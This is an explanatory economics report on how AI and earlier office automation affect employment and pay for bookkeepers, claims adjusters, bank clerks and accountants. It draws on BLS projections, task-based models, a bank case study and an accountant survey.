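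The Bureau is cautious because new technology has usually taken longer to displace workers than technologists expected, and employment still grew in many of the occupations it affected. Employers need time to work out how to use a new tool. The Bureau also has no data showing which industries AI will make more productive, and considers guesses about this highly speculative.

The Bureau assumes full employment in the final year of its projections, so the total number of jobs depends on the size of the labour force. If AI raised productivity equally in every industry, the projections would show more output and the same number of jobs. Because the method can't project mass unemployment, the projected 3.5 percent growth in total employment is not evidence that AI will leave employment intact. Only the projected differences between occupations provide any information about AI's effect on jobs.

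The Bureau acknowledges the main weakness of its methods, which is that they were designed for gradual structural change and are unlikely to give reasonable results if technology advances much faster than in the past. AI models are improving quickly, as the scores on Mercor's accounting test suggest, but the Bureau's historical argument is about how quickly insurers and banks put such models to work, which is a separate question.

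The Bureau of Labor Statistics has revised its projections unevenly so far. Its *Artificial intelligence, information technology, and employment, 2024–34* (2026) reports a projected 1.6 percent decline in jobs for general secretaries and administrative assistants in the 2024–34 edition. The next year's edition projects a 6.0 percent decline. The projections for claims adjusters have changed less, with declines of 4.4, 5.1 and 5.5 percent in the last three editions.

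Meanwhile, the Bureau's count of adjusters rose from 345,200 in 2023 to 376,100 in 2025, so even after the projected decline there would be more adjusters in 2035 than in 2023. Some of that rise may come from changes in measurement, but it shows that a ten-year projection is a poor guide to the next two years. Bloomberg Tax's *US Is Starting to See Heavy Job Losses in Roles Exposed to AI* (2026) reports that employment in a wider set of 18 occupations that the Bureau had flagged as exposed to AI fell 0.2 percent in the year to May 2025, while total employment rose 0.8 percent.

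### Shrinking without layoffs

The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects 85,600 fewer bookkeeping clerks by 2035 but 144,100 openings for them every year, because people constantly leave the occupation. The Bureau's *Occupational openings and separations* defines openings as the change in employment plus separations, meaning workers who retire, leave the labour force for another reason or move to a different occupation. Taking the same job at another firm doesn't count as a separation.

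Turning the definition around gives the number of people who leave. Bookkeeping loses about 8,600 jobs a year, so separations must be about 152,700, which is 144,100 plus 8,600. The same sum works for the other occupations with published openings:

| Occupation | Leave each year | Employers replace | Not replaced | Share not replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks | 152,700 | 144,100 | 8,600 | 6% |
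| Tellers | 31,300 | 26,800 | 4,500 | 14% |
| Claims adjusters, examiners and investigators | 23,000 | 20,900 | 2,100 | 9% |
| Insurance underwriters | 7,300 | 6,800 | 500 | 7% |

Employers could therefore achieve the whole projected decline in bookkeeping jobs by not replacing about one in eighteen of the clerks who leave. Data entry keyers have the steepest projected decline of the occupations discussed here, but it is only about 3 percent a year. About 10 percent of bookkeeping clerks leave their occupation each year, and if keyers leave at a similar rate, attrition would be enough to cover the decline in their jobs too.

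Some workers may still be laid off. Separations include people who lost their jobs and then found work in another occupation, and national totals don't show what happens in particular places. An insurer that closes a processing centre in one town will dismiss people there even if an insurer in another state is hiring clerks.

Employment could also fall much faster than the Bureau projects without layoffs. If employers stopped replacing bookkeeping clerks and 10 percent kept leaving each year, the occupation would shrink by about 40 percent in five years through attrition alone. In practice fewer clerks would leave, because many of those who leave move to other occupations, which may be shrinking as well. People looking for a first job in bookkeeping would be affected before those already working in it, because the occupation would take in no newcomers during those five years.

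## Why can automating part of a job cut employment, or raise it?

Software that saves bookkeeping clerks a third of their time could leave employers needing a third fewer of them. But employers could need as many clerks as before, or more, if cheaper bookkeeping attracted enough new customers. A short formula captures much of economists' standard model of why the result varies. Several papers from 2025 and 2026 argue that the simple version gives wrong answers because the tasks within a job depend on each other.

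### Displacement, productivity and new tasks

In *Automation and New Tasks*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) treat production as a set of tasks, each done by either people or machines. In their model, technology changes the demand for labour through three effects, all of which could occur in a claims office.

The displacement effect cuts employment because software takes over tasks that people used to do. When software reads a homeowner's email and fills in the claim record, the insurer needs fewer clerk hours for each claim. The productivity effect can raise employment. Each claim now costs less to handle, so the insurer can lower its premiums and sell more policies. Those policies bring in more claims, and clerks still have to do the tasks that remain, such as phoning plumbers. The reinstatement effect can also raise employment, through new tasks that people do better than machines. In the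 claims office, these could include sample checks and following up suspicious claims.

New tasks always raise the demand for labour in this model, but they can add little work. In the earlier example of 1,000 claims, the software removed 125 hours of clerks' work and the sample checks added 7 hours.

The productivity effect can be small too. In their lecture slides *Expertise*, Autor and Thompson (2026) describe the fall in labour demand as the first-order effect of automation in such models and any gain to workers as second-order. The gain may disappear if the automation is only "so-so", meaning barely cheaper than the people it replaces. An insurer that pays nearly as much for claims software as it paid its clerks has little savings to pass on to customers.

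Acemoglu and Restrepo also estimated the effects from industry data that predate language models. They attribute three decades of slowing employment growth to faster displacement, especially in manufacturing, along with fewer new tasks and slower productivity growth.

### From hours saved to jobs

Suppose that a case, which could be a claim, a loan file or a month of bookkeeping, now takes only a fraction *h* of the hours it used to. If this labour was a share *a* of the cost of the service and the other costs stay the same, the cost per case falls from 1 to

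c = a·h + (1 − a)

If the price falls in line with the cost, customers buy c^(−e) times as many cases. Here *e* is the demand elasticity, the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by one percent. Each case needs *h* times the old hours, so employment changes by the factor

h · c^(−e)

In the 1,000-claim example, the system cut the time spent on documents by 59 percent. If document work is half of a job, hours per case fall by about 30 percent, so *h* is 0.7. The formula then gives these changes in employment:

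| Labour's share of cost | e = 0.4 | e = 1 | e = 1.5 | Elasticity at which employment holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of it (a = 1) | −19% | 0% | +20% | 1 |
| Half (a = 0.5) | −25% | −18% | −11% | about 2.2 |

The top row shows the rule people usually quote. Imas illustrates it in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* with a firm whose ten workers each make one calculator a day. If each learns to make ten and customers want no more calculators than before, nine workers lose their jobs. If demand is elastic, meaning that *e* is above 1, the firm hires. This rule is exact only when labour is the whole cost. When labour is half the cost, a 30 percent saving in hours lowers the price by only 15 percent, so customers have to respond more than twice as strongly to keep everyone employed. For small savings, the elasticity needed to keep employment steady is roughly 1 divided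 by labour's share of the cost.

A value of 0.7 for *h* means that each worker handles 43 percent more cases, which may be optimistic. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a review in which AI usually raised productivity on individual tasks by 20 to 60 percent in controlled studies and by 15 to 30 percent in most real workplaces. If productivity across whole jobs rose by 15 to 30 percent, employment would fall by 11 to 19 percent instead of 25, assuming that labour makes up half the cost and the elasticity is 0.4.

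The formula leaves out several things that can be as large as the effects it includes:

- The software costs money. If it costs a tenth of the old cost per case, the 20 percent gain in the top row becomes a 2 percent loss.
- Firms may keep some of the savings as profit. If an all-labour firm cuts its price by only half of what it saves, the 20 percent gain becomes an 11 percent loss. If it cuts nothing, employment falls by 30 percent whatever the elasticity.
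- New tasks add hours back. If clerks spend a tenth of their old hours on suspicious claims, *h* rises to 0.8, and the 25 percent loss in the bottom row shrinks to 17 percent.

It also assumes that customers have as much to spend as before. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) argues that displaced workers buy less, and that each firm ignores this because other firms lose most of the sales. Firms therefore automate more than is good for them as a group. One insurer's clerks are too few for this to matter, but if many industries automated at once, demand could shrink even as prices fell.

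Gans's *The Last Ten Per Cent* quotes a popular reassurance from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who said in May 2026 that if AI automates 90 percent of a job, "then everyone does the 10 percent of the job." For everyone to stay employed when each case takes a tenth of the hours, customers would have to buy ten times as many cases. If labour is half the cost, the price would fall by 45 percent, and by the same formula, customers would buy ten times as many only if the elasticity were about 3.9.

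### How much more would customers buy?

Economists have few estimates of *e* for financial services. Imas has called for a "Manhattan Project" to collect data on prices and demand across the economy, according to AllMind's *The one piece of data that could actually shed light*, a short news summary. OpenAI's *The AI Jobs Transition Framework* scores more than 900 US occupations on demand elasticity, exposure to AI and how much they need a human. Because there is so little price data, those scores probably rest more on judgement than on measured responses to price changes. The way audits, claims, loans and bookkeeping are sold gives some idea of what to expect for each.

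Listed companies must have their accounts audited every year, so a cheaper audit creates hardly any additional ones. Some private companies choose to have an audit, perhaps because a lender wants one, and they may respond to price. The price elasticity of demand for audits is therefore probably well below 1. The amount of work in each audit is more flexible. If the audit firm spends the hours it saves on testing more items, *h* doesn't fall.

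Nobody shops for claims. People buy insurance, and the number of claims then depends mostly on how many pipes burst. Clerks' pay is also a small part of the premium. If it were 5 percent, a 30 percent saving in hours would lower the premium by 1.5 percent, and employment would fall by 29 percent even at an elasticity of 1. Demand elasticity would have to reach about 24 before employment held, which isn't plausible for the market as a whole. (Easier claiming might lead people to report small losses they used to ignore, but this depends on convenience more than on price.)

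Loans are similar. A lender might spend $3,000 on processing labour for a $300,000 mortgage at 6 percent. The borrower would pay about $87,000 in interest over the first five years. Cutting the processing labour by 30 percent would save $900, or about 1 percent of that interest. Even borrowers who are very sensitive to cost would take out few additional mortgages for a saving that small.

Bookkeeping seems the most likely of the four to have elastic demand, since labour makes up most of its cost and many small businesses do their own books or do them badly. Some would hire a bookkeeper at half the price. But owners can buy the same software and may find it easier to do the books themselves than to hire anyone, a choice the formula leaves out.

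A single firm can face much more elastic demand than its industry. An insurer that uses automation software to lower its premiums before its rivals do can win customers from them and keep all its clerks busy, while the rivals need fewer clerks. Once every insurer has the software, this advantage disappears.

High elasticity may also protect fewer jobs than the formula suggests. The formula assumes that every new case needs human hours, but *Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) simulates a labour market in which AI workers can also fill the new positions. At an elasticity of 1.5, unemployment rose by 7.2 percentage points. Most of the people firms dismissed found work again, and reduced hiring accounted for 13.0 of the 21.6 jobs lost in an average run, with layoffs accounting for the other 8.6. At an elasticity of 4, unemployment rose by only 0.7 points, because firms grew enough to take on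 AI workers without replacing the people they had. AI workers did about a third of the work in either case. The exact thresholds mean little because the economy is simulated, but the results suggest that an elasticity a little above 1 may not be enough to protect jobs.

### When the remaining task limits the output

The formula assumes that software can remove a task's hours without changing the rest of the job. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) instead models output as the quality of each task multiplied together, so good typing cannot make up for a botched decision. The name comes from the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, and from economist Michael Kremer's 1993 theory, in which one badly done task can ruin the whole product.

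Suppose a clerk spends ten hours a week on each of four tasks: sorting, data entry, checking and dealing with policyholders. Each task starts with a quality of 1, and quality rises in proportion to the time spent. Output is the product of the four qualities, so it starts at 1 × 1 × 1 × 1 = 1. Software then takes over sorting and data entry and does them as well as the clerk did. The clerk now has 20 hours for each of the other two tasks, so output rises to 1 × 1 × 2 × 2 = 4, whereas halving the hours per case would only have doubled it. Even if the software did its two tasks half as well as the clerk, output would not fall (0.5 × 0.5 × 2 × 2 = 1). In general, if software takes over *k* of *n* tasks at a fraction θ of the worker's quality, output rises when θ^k · (n/(n − k))^(n − k) is above 1.

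Gans and Goldfarb call this the focus mechanism. They conclude that partial automation can raise workers' pay, and that exposure scores overstate displacement when they simply add up a job's tasks. Growiec (2021) similarly found in *Automation, Partial and Full* that automating some steps of a complex task raises demand for human work on the remaining steps, while automating all of them lowers it.

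Clerical work doesn't fit the focus mechanism very well. Once a clerk has established whether the address on an invoice matches the policy, spending more time on the check won't improve the result. Gans himself expects displacement to be more direct in clerical work than in professional services, where judgement can remain the bottleneck. The mechanism also requires workers to be able to move their time freely to the remaining tasks. *The Directions of Technical Change* (2026) points out that most models assume this, although a fast typist may be poor at calming an angry policyholder.

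Even where the focus mechanism works, demand determines headcount. In the example above, an insurer would need only a quarter of its clerks if its customers wanted no more output than before.

Jobs with few tasks are at greater risk. Imas gives the example of a firm deciding whether to spend $10 million to automate one task. If the job has 19 other tasks, the firm still needs the worker afterwards. If it is the last task that people do, the firm saves the whole salary, so it has a much stronger reason to spend the money. Data entry keyers, who mostly type and compare, are closer to the second case than claims clerks are. A commenter on Imas's essay concluded that workers in jobs with more tasks could become more and more valuable until the last task is automated, and then lose the job all at once.

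### Checking and handing over work

Document work usually runs in sequence, and *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models it that way. A person has to check what the AI produces, but if the AI does several steps in a row, the person needs to check only the last one. Adding a step doesn't add checking time directly, but it makes failure more likely, and after each failure the AI tries again and the person checks again. If one check takes *t* minutes and the AI succeeds at the steps with probabilities q₁, q₂ and so on, the expected checking time is t/(q₁ × q₂ × …).

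One of their examples has four steps, two that suit AI and two that don't. If their units of time are minutes, a suitable step takes 8 minutes by hand. With AI, each attempt takes 6 minutes to check and has a 70 percent chance of being right, so getting a correct result takes 8.6 minutes on average (6/0.7), which is slower than working by hand. An unsuitable step takes 6 minutes by hand, and the AI succeeds only 30 percent of the time. If the two kinds of step alternate, the firm therefore uses no AI, and the work takes 28 minutes. If the suitable steps are next to each other, one check covers both. The AI gets both right 49 percent of the time, so they take 12.2 minutes on average (6/0.49) instead of 16 by hand, and the total falls to 24.2 minutes.

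The two arrangements would get the same exposure score because their steps are the same, but *h* in the formula is 1 for one and 0.87 for the other. Adding up the savings from each task can also make *h* too high. In another of their examples, people are better than AI at a step between two others, but the firm gives AI all three because stopping for a person in the middle would take longer. The three steps take 15.6 minutes as a chain and 35.4 if each goes to whoever does it best.

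The model assumes that the final check catches every failure, which is generous given how often reviewers accept wrong answers.

In this model, time savings also rise unevenly as AI improves. In a two-step example, the firm uses no AI until AI's success rate on the easier step reaches 50 percent. It then hands over only that step until the rate reaches about 92 percent, when chaining both steps becomes worthwhile. So if AI improves for several years with little effect on staffing, that is weak evidence about what will happen the next year.

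Demirer and colleagues tested the idea by combining data on what people use Claude for with the order of steps in documented business processes. AI did neighbouring steps together far more often than expected by chance. It was also more likely to do a step when it did the steps around it. For occupations, they had to use a language model to order the tasks, but its ordering agreed fairly well with records of real processes. The test supports their account of which steps firms automate, but it includes no data on jobs.

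Handing work from one person to another also takes time, because the second person has to learn what the first one did. Suppose an adjuster who costs 60 cents a minute takes 10 minutes to decide a claim, and a clerk who costs 20 cents a minute takes 4 minutes to post the payment. The adjuster spends another 5 minutes writing up the decision for the clerk. The model assumes that a worker trained for both jobs costs the sum of the two rates, or 80 cents a minute.

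| | Two people | One person |
|---|---|---|
| Posting by hand (4 minutes) | $9.80 | $11.20 |
| Posting with AI (1 minute of checking) | $9.20 | $8.80 |

Before the AI is introduced, splitting the work between two people is cheaper. Afterwards, so little posting is left that handing it to the clerk is no longer worth the write-up, and the adjuster takes it over. The clerk's hours fall to zero in this example, although the simple formula would predict that a quarter remain. Demirer and colleagues stress that AI can also have the opposite effect, splitting jobs up by making hand-offs quicker. Gans (2026), in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, finds that AI can redraw jobs in this way without automating any task.

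### Jobs that come apart and jobs that don't

Garicano, Li and Wu (2026) argue in *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* that AI's effect on a job depends on the cost of separating its tasks. If a firm can cheaply take a task out of a job, the job is a weak bundle. AI then narrows the job, and employment falls if demand for the product is inelastic enough. If separating the task is expensive, the job is a strong bundle, and AI helps the worker without replacing them.

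In Silicon Continent's *The task is not the job*, Garicano calls bookkeeping clerks' work a weak bundle because recording and reconciling transactions are easy to separate from the rest of the job. He calls accountants' work a strong bundle because an accountant applies tax law to a particular client, signs the audit and is legally responsible if it is wrong. He also describes a Chinese customer service firm that kept its human agents after two years of using its own AI. Customers with routine questions often had delicate ones too, and switching between AI and people each time would have cost too much. An insurer's claims line probably faces the same problem.

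His evidence on the two accounting occupations is weaker than it looks because it relies partly on official projections, which are forecasts and count partners and trainees together. Gans finds that a bundle of tasks can protect the top job while the less expert role that used to do the automated task disappears. The same strong bundle might therefore preserve the job of the partner who signs an audit and eliminate that of the junior who tested the invoices.

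Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, provide the closest test of these ideas on real employment. They used résumés to identify the AI applications that firms built between 2010 and 2023, and matched those applications to the tasks of each occupation in the firm. To separate cause from effect, they used the fact that some firms had long hired from universities that later produced many AI graduates, which made AI cheaper for those firms to adopt.

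In one study, a one-standard-deviation rise in the average AI exposure of an occupation's tasks cut that occupation's share of the firm's jobs by about 14.5 percent over five years. A similar rise in how far the exposure was concentrated in a few tasks increased the share by about 7.5 percent, as one would expect if workers moved their time to tasks that AI did not take over. An adjuster who has only the typing automated should therefore do better than a keyer who types all day.

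Firms that adopted AI also grew faster, which offset most of the losses overall. Business, financial and engineering occupations still did worst, and their share of employment fell by nearly 2 percent over five years. The data mostly predate language models, which can take over many more of a clerk's tasks at once and so may leave clerks less room to move to other work. Adopters may also have grown partly by taking business from competitors, and that growth would not protect jobs once every insurer and bank had the same tools.

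## What did earlier office automation do to clerks' jobs and pay?

Typewriters increased the number of clerks. Each machine needed a typist, and cheaper writing led businesses to keep more records and hire more people to produce them, as *The Past, Present, and Future of Office Work* describes. Office and administrative jobs grew from under 12 percent of US employment in 1950 to about 17 percent in 1980. Then personal computers spread, and by 2019 the share was back to its 1950s level, according to NBER's *Computerization's Impacts on Office Jobs and Salaries* (2022). Pay rose in some clerical occupations that shrank and fell in some that grew.

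### One bank, two floors

In *Upstairs, Downstairs*, Autor, Levy and Murnane (2002) studied a large US bank, which they call Cabot Bank, as it replaced paper cheques with digital images. Over 15 months they held 25 interviews, watched staff at work for about ten hours in each of two departments, and collected the bank's records of pay and productivity.

The deposit department, downstairs, handled 2.8 million cheques a day. Before the change, a "proof machine operator" did the whole job. She pulled out the staples, turned the cheques to face the same way, keyed in the amounts and compared the total with the customer's deposit slip. If the two didn't match, she looked for the error.

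In 1994 the bank began photographing every cheque and using OCR to read the amounts. By 1999 the software could read 57 percent of them. The bank tuned it much as an insurer would set a confidence threshold today, weighing the cost of misread amounts against the cost of sending legible cheques to a person. Managers split the rest of the operator's work into three jobs:

| Job | Hourly pay (1998 dollars) | Workers per million cheques |
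|---|---|---|
| Before: proof machine operator | $10.03 | 67 |
| After: cheque preparer (staples, facing) | $9.51 | 16 |
| After: keyer (amounts the software couldn't read) | $10 plus a bonus, up to $13.50 in total | 15 |
| After: image balancer (finding errors) | $11.00 | 22 |

Labour per million cheques fell by 21 percent, from 67 workers to 53. Average pay rose by between 2 and 12 percent, depending on the keyers' bonuses. The department still grew, from 67 people in 1988 to 148 in 1998, because the bank was buying other banks and taking over their cheques. At the old productivity it would have needed about 188 people, so the new system displaced around 40 jobs without any layoffs.

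The exceptions department, upstairs, handled the 3 percent of cheques that needed individual attention, such as overdrafts, stop-payment orders and large cheques whose signatures had to be verified. Each clerk dealt with one kind of problem. A customer short of cash might write several cheques and then try to stop them, which could create all three problems at once. Three clerks would then each pull the same cheque from a box, and the bank might wrongly charge the customer two fees.

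Managers asked the clerks what irritated them about the work. The clerks wanted to divide it by customer instead of by type of problem, and the bank agreed. After 80 hours of training, each clerk handled every exception on a block of accounts. The staff needed for 65,000 exceptions a day fell from 650 to 530 before the images arrived, and to 470 afterwards. Autor and colleagues attribute about two-thirds of the gain to the reorganisation.

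Hourly pay upstairs rose 27 percent, from $10.64 to $13.50. The rise for a typical clerk was probably smaller, since the first figure covers only the lower-grade staff and the second seems to cover the whole unit. The bank had also started recruiting college graduates, so some of the higher pay went to new hires. About 30 percent of the staff left each year, which let the bank shrink the department through attrition. The Boston Fed's *Upstairs, Downstairs* (2002), a plain-language account by the same researchers, reports that high school graduates had held almost all of the 180 jobs that disappeared.

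The same cheque images had different effects on the two floors because the tasks on each floor were related differently. Downstairs, removing the staples from a deposit didn't help a clerk find errors in it. Once images made it almost effortless to pass a cheque to the next person, it made sense to split up the job. Upstairs, doing one task helped with another, because a clerk who had seen the stop-payment order could tell that the overdraft was a mistake.

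Managers' choices also shaped the jobs. Downstairs, they followed a template from the equipment vendor, while the vice-president in charge of exceptions wanted "fewer people doing more work in more interesting jobs." Other banks bought imaging systems and kept their narrow exceptions jobs. A study of one bank can't show which arrangement would prevail in the long run, but it shows that the software alone didn't determine what clerks earned.

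### Expert and inexpert tasks

Autor later worked with Neil Thompson on a general theory of when automation raises pay. Their theory starts from expertise, the skill needed for a specific task, which earns higher pay only if the result is valuable and few people can produce it. Crossing guards and air traffic controllers both prevent collisions, but the median earnings in Autor and Thompson's lecture slides are $36,370 a year for guards and $137,380 for controllers.

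Most jobs combine expert and inexpert tasks, and the worker must be able to do every task that machines don't. Suppose a bookkeeping clerk files papers, adds up columns and reconciles the bank statement with the ledger. If software takes over the filing and adding, the clerk spends the week reconciling and gets through more accounts. Someone who could only file and add no longer qualifies, so the job gets harder to enter and pays more. If software takes over the reconciling instead, anyone who can file and add can do the job. Pay falls, and employment can grow as new people come in.

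Whether a task counts as expert work depends on the job. Proofreading is a side task for a professor but the main skill of an editorial assistant, so proofreading software could raise the professor's pay and cut the assistant's.

In the formal model, expert tasks range in difficulty from 0 to 1. A worker with expertise *e* can do any task up to *e*. An occupation's rank, φ, is the difficulty of its hardest task. Machines can do every expert task up to a level *I*, which rises over time. Each job also contains generic tasks, such as greeting customers, which anyone can do and machines never take over.

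While automation (*I*) is below an occupation's threshold (φ), each advance raises pay if the machines are productive enough, because they make the worker's remaining time more valuable. When *I* reaches φ, the last expert task is automated and anyone can enter the occupation. Pay immediately falls to the level of other unskilled jobs, and employment jumps. If φ is 0.6, sufficiently productive machines raise pay as *I* reaches 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, but pay falls when *I* reaches 0.6.

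The model doesn't fully support the idea that removing easy tasks narrows entry. In the model, everyone in a job can already do its hardest task, so removing an easy one disqualifies nobody. Employment in that job stays flat and falls only relative to jobs that have just opened up. For entry to narrow, some clerks must have been doing mostly the easy tasks before, as the clerks upstairs at Cabot Bank did. Autor and Thompson avoid this problem by testing the theory on the average expertise of a job's tasks instead of the hardest one.

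### Scoring tasks by their vocabulary

No statistical agency records how expert a task is, so Autor and Thompson infer it from the words in official job descriptions. Specialists coin words for things they discuss often and other people rarely do, so a task that is hard to describe without a word like "conduit" is probably specialised. They give a word a high score if it is rare and used mostly in one subject. "Elasticity", which nearly always comes from economics, therefore scores higher than "pernicious", which is also rare but appears in many fields.

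The word frequencies come from a guide to 140,000 words in school and college texts. A ten-point difference on its scale means one word is ten times rarer than another, and "luminance" and "color" are about 30 points apart. A task's score is the average for its words, and an occupation's score is the average for its tasks, measured in standard deviations of the 1980 scores.

This method rated old-fashioned words such as "mop" as expert until Autor and Thompson adjusted the scores with a list of 3,000 words that nine- and ten-year-olds know. It also scores managers too low because their job descriptions are full of vague phrases like "prepare plans". Even so, in 2018 an occupation that scored one standard deviation higher paid roughly 17 percent more than others whose workers had similar education. Among clerical jobs the premium was only about 8 percent, without adjusting for education, so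 the measure is less informative about clerks than about workers in general.

To find out which tasks had disappeared, Autor and Thompson had to match tasks in the 1977 Dictionary of Occupational Titles with those in the 2018 O*NET database, which describes the same tasks in different words. They used an OpenAI model to turn each description into a list of 1,536 numbers, so that descriptions with similar meanings had similar lists. Two tasks counted as the same if the distance between their lists was below a threshold, which Autor and Thompson chose after checking 600 proposed matches by hand. They counted a 1977 task with no match in 2018 as removed, and a 2018 task with no match in 1977 as added.

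Between 1977 and 2018, file clerks, for example, kept putting papers in cabinets but stopped operating keypunch machines and started entering data into computers. Their 1977 tasks had an average expertise score of 0.22. The 13 percent of those tasks that disappeared averaged −1.55, so losing them raised the occupation's score by 0.23. But the new tasks, about 5 percent of the 2018 list, had such plain descriptions that they lowered the score by 0.28, so file clerks became slightly less expert on this measure.

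Autor and Thompson measured changes in expertise and in the number of tasks for 303 occupations and compared them with pay and employment from 1980 to 2018. A rise of 0.1 standard deviations in expertise was associated with about 1.8 percent higher pay and 5 percent lower employment, holding the number of tasks constant. Occupations with a 10 percent increase in tasks had 3.3 percent higher pay and 14 percent more workers.

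### Bookkeepers and stock clerks

Bookkeeping clerks and stock clerks both spent much of their time on routine work that computers later took over, and their fortunes diverged:

| | 1980 | 2018 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | −32% |
| Their real hourly pay | $13.07 | $18.17 | +39% |
| Stock and inventory clerks | 0.538 million | 1.48 million | +175% |
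| Their real hourly pay | $14.30 | $12.43 | −13% |

(The Bureau of Labor Statistics' count of 1.5 million bookkeeping clerks in 2025 comes from a different source, so the two can't be joined into one trend.)

According to Autor and Thompson, accounting software took over bookkeeping clerks' filing and arithmetic, leaving them with reconciliation and problem-solving. Inventory systems and handheld scanners took over stock clerks' tracking and price calculations, which had once required training, leaving them with counting and shelving.

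Average real pay across all US workers rose by roughly a quarter between 1980 and 2018, so bookkeeping clerks gained only about 10 percent relative to the average. If hours per worker didn't change, the occupation's total pay fell by about 5 percent over those years, while the number of clerks fell by a third.

### Is expertise the reason bookkeeping jobs disappeared?

Autor and Thompson acknowledge another explanation. If demand was saturated, employers would have needed fewer clerks even if the job was no harder to enter. Their model rules this out by assuming that the demand elasticity for every occupation's output is above 1. This is a strong assumption for bookkeeping because a company needs its books done only once.

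Saturated demand alone wouldn't be expected to raise any clerk's pay, but it can raise average pay if employers cut the least skilled clerks first. Higher average pay is therefore weaker evidence for the expertise explanation than it seems. In an office with four clerks on $10 an hour and six on $16, the average is $13.60. If the four lower-paid clerks leave, the average rises 18 percent to $16, though nobody has had a raise. Autor and Thompson tried to separate changes in who does a job from changes in what the job pays, but their data weren't precise enough.

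A similar doubt applies to the growth in stock clerks. Online retail created a huge demand for warehouse work, which could explain much of that growth whether or not scanners made the job easier to enter.

The effect is also modest. Expertise in clerical jobs rose by about 0.12 standard deviations over the whole period, which predicts only about 2 percent higher pay. For expertise alone to explain the bookkeepers' 10 percent relative gain, it would have had to rise by nearly 0.6 standard deviations in their occupation, about five times as much. This is possible for one occupation, but the comparison of the two clerks illustrates the effect and doesn't prove it.

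A stronger test uses the fact that computers mainly removed routine tasks. Autor and Thompson calculated how each occupation's expertise would change if it lost all its routine tasks from 1977. Pay grew faster in occupations predicted to become more expert and slower in those predicted to become less expert. This is good evidence for the theory's prediction about pay.

The evidence on employment is weaker. Autor and Thompson found no clear effect in the full sample, and one appeared only after they dropped four occupations whose employment had collapsed, including telephone operators and office machine operators. They justify this by saying their model assumes every job includes some work that machines can't do. But two of the four were office jobs left with almost no such work, which is the outcome clerks worry about most. The test also leaves out typists and bank tellers, because all their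 1977 tasks counted as routine and none were left to score. That classification was too strict for tellers, since banks still employ them. The theory may fit claims clerks quite well but data entry keyers badly.

Job adverts provide more direct evidence that employers raised their requirements. In *Computerization of White Collar Jobs*, Dillender and Forsythe (2022) analyzed 8 million adverts for office jobs posted in 2007 and from 2010 to 2016. When a firm started asking for particular software, it also asked for more education and added more demanding tasks to the job. In areas with more software adoption, office-support employment fell and pay for college graduates in those jobs rose by over 3 percent, while demand for office workers without degrees weakened.

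This matches the bookkeepers' pattern, except that the NBER summary reports no fall in demand for traditional office tasks after firms adopted the software. Skill requirements seem to have risen because employers added harder work while keeping the easy work.

### What if AI does the expert checking?

Older software could do only tasks whose steps a programmer could write down, which in bookkeeping were mostly the inexpert ones. In *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson (2026) argue that AI can also take on expert tasks because it learns from examples and can pick up skills that people have but can't explain. Current systems are much better at copying facts than at judging what they mean, so the old pattern of fewer but better-paid clerks may continue for a while. If AI learns to reconcile accounts and resolve discrepancies reliably, their model predicts the opposite, and clerks' pay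 would drop.

The same tool can raise pay for some workers in an office and lower it for others. Autor and Thompson give the example of AI that takes over routine coding. They expect pay to rise for senior engineers, who have harder work to do, and fall for junior engineers, whose main skill was routine coding. In an accounts office, software that checks reconciliations would probably help the controller who reviews them and hurt the clerk who prepares them.

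One model of automation predicts that when technology takes over the expert part of a job, pay falls but employment grows. Thompson gives the example of taxi drivers in MIT Sloan's *A new look at how automation changes the value of labor*. Satellite navigation made knowledge of the streets less valuable, so pay fell and the number of drivers grew. That growth needed more passengers, but cheaper claims handling would bring in few extra claims. If AI takes over the expert part of a claims clerk's job, pay and employment could therefore both fall. The model rules out this outcome because it assumes elastic demand.

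Much also depends on whether the remaining work is inexpert. A phone call to an upset policyholder would score low on Autor and Thompson's measure because its description uses ordinary words, but plenty of people are bad at it. Freund and Mann, two economists who model automation by language models, allow workers to be good at different things instead of ranking them on one scale. In their simulated results for office jobs, which are not observed wages, people who specialise in processing information leave and lose pay, while those who are good with customers or at coordinating work stay and earn more. If the model is right, the clerks who are best at finding errors have the most to lose from AI that finds them, and clerks who are good on the phone could get a raise.

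## What happens to accountants' and bookkeepers' work when AI makes the entries?

Autor and Thompson's theory predicts lower pay for bookkeepers if AI learns the expert part of their work. Accounting firms already use software that attempts some of this expert work by reconciling accounts as well as making the entries. *Human + AI in Accounting* (Choi and Xie, 2025) found that accountants who use AI supported more clients each week, closed the books sooner and spent less of their time on data entry. Benchek and colleagues cite a 2026 version of the same survey of 277 accountants. The survey describes in some detail how accountants' weeks changed, but it doesn't show how many accountants firms need.

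### From a bank line to a ledger entry

Choi and Xie worked with a San Francisco company that licenses its software to accounting firms. Suppose one of those firms keeps the books of a small design studio whose bank statement shows an $86.40 card payment to a restaurant. An accountant working by hand looks for the receipt, finds out whether the meal was for a client or for staff, chooses an account in the ledger and enters the amount. The software reads the bank statement and the receipt, proposes an account and attaches a confidence score, as PYMNTS's *Does Gen AI in Accounting Live up to the Hype?* describes. The accountant can accept or change the proposal.

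The software also records accruals and reconciles accounts, according to Choi and Xie's *Generative AI in Financial Reporting*, a summary of the project. An accrual is a cost that a business has run up but hasn't yet paid, such as December's electricity when the bill comes in January. It isn't on the bank statement, so someone has to estimate it from past bills or a contract, which takes more judgement than categorizing a restaurant payment.

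### A survey, a vendor's records and a small experiment

In November 2024 and March 2025, Choi and Xie asked the 277 accountants about three consecutive working weeks, including their number of clients, billable hours, time spent on each kind of task and use of AI, according to Journal of Accountancy's *Calculating AI's impact on CPAs*. Nine of the accountants worked for the partner company and nearly all the others used its software, according to *Some good news for human accountants in the face of generative AI* (2025), a post on an economics blog. The group was therefore probably more open to AI than accountants in general. Only about 38 percent had built AI into their work, up from 23 percent a year earlier, according to Resourceful Finance Pro's *AI in Accounting*. That is about 105 accountants, of whom only about 28 used AI every day.

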